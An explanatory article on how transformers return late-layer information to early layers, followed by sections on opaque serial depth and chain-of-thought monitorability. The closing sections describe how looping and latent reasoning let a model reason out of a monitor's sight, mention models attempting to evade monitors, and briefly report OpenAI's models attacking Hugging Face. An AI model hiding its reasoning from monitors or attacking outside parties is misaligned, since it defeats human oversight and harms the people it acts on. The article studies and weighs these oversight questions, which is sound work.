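Researchers have to choose the layers for back-patching, so a model in ordinary use needs another way to return late information to its early layers. The model can write the information as text, or developers can connect later layers to earlier ones or run the layers more than once. The last two methods also let a model reason for longer without writing anything a person could check.

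### Writing the step down

Chain of thought lets a model feed information from its late layers back into its early layers by writing it out. Once the hypothetical 32-layer model asked about the Atacama Desert has written "Chile", the MLPs in layers 8 to 16 can retrieve "Santiago", no matter how late in the network "Chile" first formed.

But the model can write only what has reached the position it is writing from. If "Chile" forms at "Desert" after layer 21 and the critical window lasts until layer 24, "Chile" can still reach the output. If the window ends at layer 20, the model can't write "Chile" for the same reason it couldn't use it to answer. It would first have to restate the question, which would give it another chance to process the desert's name.

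In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) observed the return path in DeepSeek V3, a large open model, as it solved short chains of equations. When the model wrote out its steps, the logit lens showed each intermediate value just before the position where the model wrote it. When the model answered directly, the values appeared together at the answer position, with the earlier steps in lower layers and the answer in higher ones.

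Chain of thought requires no change to the architecture, but a chain of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes, and each pass can start only after the previous one has finished.

### Connecting high layers to low ones

Fan, Lavril and colleagues built a return path into the architecture in 2020. Their Feedback Transformer combines the states from all the layers at a position into one memory vector,

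m(i) = Σ_ℓ w_ℓ h(i, ℓ)

with learned weights w_ℓ that add up to one. Every layer at later positions attends to these memory vectors instead of the previous layer's states. A feature that forms in the top layer at one word is then available to the bottom layer at the next. This was the variant that solved the grid-walking task. The price is slow training, one token at a time.

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, added a similar path to existing models. The model first runs normally and keeps its hidden states. An extra attention step then computes

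B = softmax(h_s W_Q (h_t W_K)ᵀ / √d′) (h_t W_V) W_O

where h_s holds the states at a low layer, h_t holds those from higher layers, d′ is the length of the query vectors and the W matrices are new. In ordinary attention, h_s and h_t would come from the same layer. The model adds B to the input of the low layer and runs again with the result. This costs up to a second full pass, but the new matrices amount to only 0.002% of Llama 3 8B's parameters.

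The design is based on a diagnosis of why LLaMA 2 7B fails at two-hop questions. Yu and colleagues put the relations after the subject, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is", so the hidden state at "Mozart" can't reflect either relation. On 568 questions about people, the model gave the right answer (here, Leopold) 52.3% of the time and the bridge entity (Maria) 42.4% of the time. In the other 5.3%, it skipped the first relation, which in this example would mean naming Mozart's own spouse.

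They traced which neurons raised the probability of the predicted word, and which earlier neurons had activated them. When the model wrongly named the bridge entity, "Maria", it relied more heavily on the position of "mother". That position receives no information from later words, so its hidden states are the same as in "Mozart's mother is", and its high layers are already preparing "Maria" as output. This information reaches the final position around layer 28, after layers 7 to 20, which expand a name into facts about the person. Only a few of the layers that combine such facts with a relation remain. Those layers make "Leopold" more likely, but the information from "mother" makes "Maria" more likely still.

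This partly supports the explanation that Biran and colleagues proposed. The representation of the bridge entity forms above most of the layers that could use it, but the model still retrieves the second fact, though weakly, and gives the bridge entity itself as the answer.

The table shows accuracy before and after Yu and colleagues added Back Attention at layer 6 and fine-tuned it. TwoHop is the question set from Biran and colleagues, StrategyQA contains yes/no questions that require several facts, and the other two sets contain maths word problems.

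| Model | TwoHop | StrategyQA | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.5 → 47.8 | 65.1 → 86.2 | 55.7 → 69.3 | 21.1 → 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 → 42.7 | 65.4 → 87.0 | 56.0 → 70.7 | 30.0 → 86.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5 → 37.0 | 62.0 → 86.3 | 44.3 → 62.0 | 15.0 → 52.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.8 → 40.1 | 71.5 → 87.8 | 63.0 → 71.7 | 26.1 → 47.2 |

The gains are large, but they are measured against the models before fine-tuning, so some of the improvement may come from training on the tasks. A fairer control would fine-tune an equally small module that reads only from its own layer. A test on sums of three numbers gives some evidence that sending information back to earlier layers matters. Back Attention raised an older Llama model's accuracy from 67.1% to 93.2% when it fed into layer 6, and the benefit declined steadily when it fed into higher layers.

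In small models trained from scratch on sums, one layer reached 83.8% accuracy, two ordinary layers 92.5%, and one layer with Back Attention 93.8%. The Back Attention model had only 57% as many parameters as the two-layer model, but it used no fewer sequential steps, because it runs its single layer twice.

### Running the same layers again

Looped or recurrent-depth models, such as Ouro, run the same layers several times before they produce a token:

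h⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁾)

Here f is the repeated stack of layers and r is the number of loops. Representations that form in the top layers during one loop reach the bottom layers in the next, at the same position as well as later ones. The best-known early example is Huginn, a language model from Geiping and colleagues (2025). *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Huginn was trained with up to 32 loops and could run with 64. According to the primer *Looped Transformers*, such models improve when run with extra loops.

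Looping should help most when the second fact lies below the layer where the bridge entity forms. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* with artificial facts, some of which they left out of the two-hop training examples. Like the model in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, an ordinary 8-layer transformer found the bridge entity in questions built from the left-out facts but never completed the second hop. A 4-layer model run twice, with the same total depth and computation, learned to answer them. Depth alone therefore can't explain the ordinary model's failure. The looped model could use the same weights for both hops, so it didn't have to learn the second fact again in higher layers.

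The looped model learned this slowly. It first memorised the training questions, then learned to combine familiar facts in new ways, and only much later combined facts it had only seen separately. Reaching this last stage took about 7,000 passes through the training data with two loops and about 2,000 with four. Training with four loops also took less time overall, even though each pass required more computation.

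Extra loops also let models answer questions with more hops than any in their training data, especially when the number of loops varied during training. But predictions got worse if the model looped too many times, which limited how many extra hops it could handle. In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) found that more loops narrowed the gap between a model's internal knowledge and its outputs, but partly because the internal knowledge got worse.

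A second pass doesn't guarantee that the model can use the information it gets back. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) included a harder test, with questions about entities that had not appeared in any two-hop training examples. The two-loop model correctly answered only 8.3% of these questions, compared with 71.1% of new questions about entities that had appeared in such examples. In both groups, the logit lens gave the right bridge entity a probability of almost 1 after the first loop. A single loop was enough to recall any individual fact, so the second loop also had the weights it needed to get from the bridge entity to the answer.

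The problem was the form of the hidden state. Its cosine similarity with the bridge entity's normal input vector was only about 0.3. Fu and colleagues took the token b that the lens ranked first and mixed its input vector E(b) into the state between the loops, without any further training:

h ← (1 − α)h + α · norm(E(b))

Setting α to 0.1 raised accuracy on the harder questions from 8.3% to 25.9%, and accuracy approached 100% when α was about 0.5. The change used only information already in the hidden state and didn't affect when that information formed, so it separates the effect of lateness from the effect of form more cleanly than back-patching does. The result also suggests that chain of thought is so effective because writing a word returns the information to the first layer in the form that layer normally receives.

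Fu and colleagues built this conversion into their looped architecture, DiscoLoop, which reached near-perfect accuracy on their artificial tasks with much less training. They used small models and invented facts, and a large model's hidden states may represent more than a single token can.

Latent chain of thought instead skips the conversion to a token and feeds the model's final hidden state back as the next input. It takes as many passes as a written chain of the same length but isn't limited to the roughly 17 bits in a token. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) examined a small model with six latent steps, which had learned from a version of itself that wrote out its calculations. On two-step problems, the intermediate result appeared in the latent steps, and accuracy fell to 3.8% when the answer position couldn't read those steps. On problems with four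 or more steps, usually only the last one or two intermediate results appeared, so a model with room for a long chain of hidden steps doesn't necessarily learn to carry one out.

### Filler tokens add positions, not depth

Some models answer more accurately if the prompt contains meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. By the routing rule, these tokens add positions but no depth. In a model with L layers, information can still move between positions at most L times, however many dots there are.

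Filler therefore can't carry late information back to earlier layers. The dots give the model more positions where it can work in parallel. In the Atacama question, the model might look up the desert's country independently at one of the dots and finish sooner. In other questions, it might retrieve two facts at separate dots instead of having to retrieve both at the same position.

Brauer and colleagues measured the benefit of filler in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On chains of equations, filler raised accuracy from 31% to 61% in DeepSeek and from 18% to 36% in Kimi. On questions such as the last letter of the capital of an Indian state, DeepSeek improved from 61% to 70%, but on adding two recalled numbers it improved only from 21% to 24%. Dots and counting sequences worked about equally well, and scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question didn't help, because those positions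 can't attend to the question. The model needs no special training to benefit from filler, and it can process filler supplied in the prompt in parallel, so it adds little waiting time.

Filler adds no layers, so the questions the model answered correctly only with filler must have been solvable within its existing layers. This is evidence that the model didn't fail them simply because it had too few layers, although it may have started some step too late to finish it at the original positions.

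When DeepSeek added two recalled numbers, the logit lens decoded the first number from the hidden states at the early dots, the second from those at later dots, and the sum from the last layers just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing. On the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same layer order as without filler, but were spread over more positions.

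Brauer and colleagues tested whether the answer depended on these states by transplanting what later positions read from the dots in one question into another. In additions with one recalled number, the donor question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. In additions with two recalled numbers, transplanting only the 12 positions that encoded the first number had 93% of the effect of transplanting all the filler.

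They then tried to recover the hidden values without knowing the question. They pooled the logit lens readings from the upper half of the network, subtracted what was common to all examples, and gave the 50 strongest tokens to another language model to interpret. Its first two guesses contained the right values in 82–94% of cases. For DeepSeek's two recalled numbers, the rate was 82.3%, but it fell to 36.4% when the list contained only numbers, because the interpreting model had been using related words, such as the names of chemical elements, to pick out the right numbers. All these rates come from questions that DeepSeek or Kimi had answered correctly, so they may overstate how well the method would work on confused reasoning.

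### How much reasoning can stay hidden

A limit on depth handicaps a model but helps anyone supervising it. If a task takes more consecutive steps than fit in one pass, a standard transformer has to write some of them down, where a monitor can read them. Korbak and colleagues regard this opportunity for monitoring as fragile and recommend that developers consider how their design decisions affect it. They also acknowledge that monitoring written reasoning misses some misbehaviour. The argument also does not cover harmful decisions that take only a few steps, because the model can make them within a single pass.

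Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the argument into a measurement. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something a person can read, such as a written token. They count simple operations on pairs of numbers instead of layers, because it isn't always clear what a layer is in a new architecture. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 with T tokens, their upper bound is

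depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 log₂ T

Doubling the number of positions adds only 20 to a total of more than 11,000, so filler barely affects the bound.

The return paths differ much more. This table applies the routing rule to a hypothetical 60-layer model and gives the longest stretch of computation, in layers, that can run without passing through a written token.

| Method | Hidden layers in a row |
|---|---|
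| Written chain of thought, any length | 60 |
| Filler tokens, any number | 60 |
| Back Attention, one extra pass | up to about 120 |
| Four loops through all the layers | 240 |
| Latent chain of thought, 1,000 steps | 60,000 |
| Feedback Transformer, 1,000 positions | 60,000 |

The Feedback Transformer belongs at the bottom of the ranking even if all its text is readable, because its hidden states also pass from the top layer at one position to the bottom layer at the next. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) are especially concerned about the full-bandwidth transformer, a recent design with the same property. They found that depth in open models has grown slowly, so doubling it by looping would equal years of ordinary growth.

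Estimates of opaque depth depend heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many tokens at once and revises them repeatedly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates its opaque depth at 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if the intermediate drafts are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable. Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human material and the developer hasn't since turned it into a code for something else. Because this rule is based on how the developer builds and trains the model, a company can calculate the depth before training starts, but a chain of thought that later becomes garbled still counts as readable.

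### The dispute over latent reasoning

The trade-off became a public dispute in September 2026, after reports that OpenAI had used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026) writes in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that looping can make a model considerably cheaper to run. Critics worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, which other companies might follow and extend until none of their models' reasoning was visible. They also pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July.

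OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, and that the depth of computation in its current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's later models may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues consider greater depth a plausible cause but say the cause is unclear.

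Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, doubts that looping causes shorter written reasoning. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write less, which could explain the shorter reasoning. However, a short chain can still leave out the step a monitor needs.

There is better evidence that architecture isn't the only cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing out their reasoning when their base model is better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes improve this ability further. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent. Keeping the number of layers fixed would therefore limit hidden reasoning without stopping it from improving, because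 a model can learn to do more with the same layers.

Some defenders of looping argue that hidden states are readable too. A commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports decoding meaningful content from Huginn after each loop and suggests looped models might be easier to interpret than ordinary ones. The near-certain bridge entities in the *DiscoLoop* experiments and the numbers recovered from filler dots support this for simple tasks. But in all these experiments the hidden content was something like a name or a number, and the model had no reason to disguise it. Brauer and colleagues restrict their claim to such cases and note that an intention to deceive would be harder to decode. Their method also needs full access to the hidden states, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

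Developers can also keep a model's reasoning in text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly while being easier to monitor, though this takes more computation. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) improved monitorability by training for it directly, including in models where it had already declined. It is uncertain whether the improvement would last through further training, or through a model's attempts to evade the monitor, as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning.
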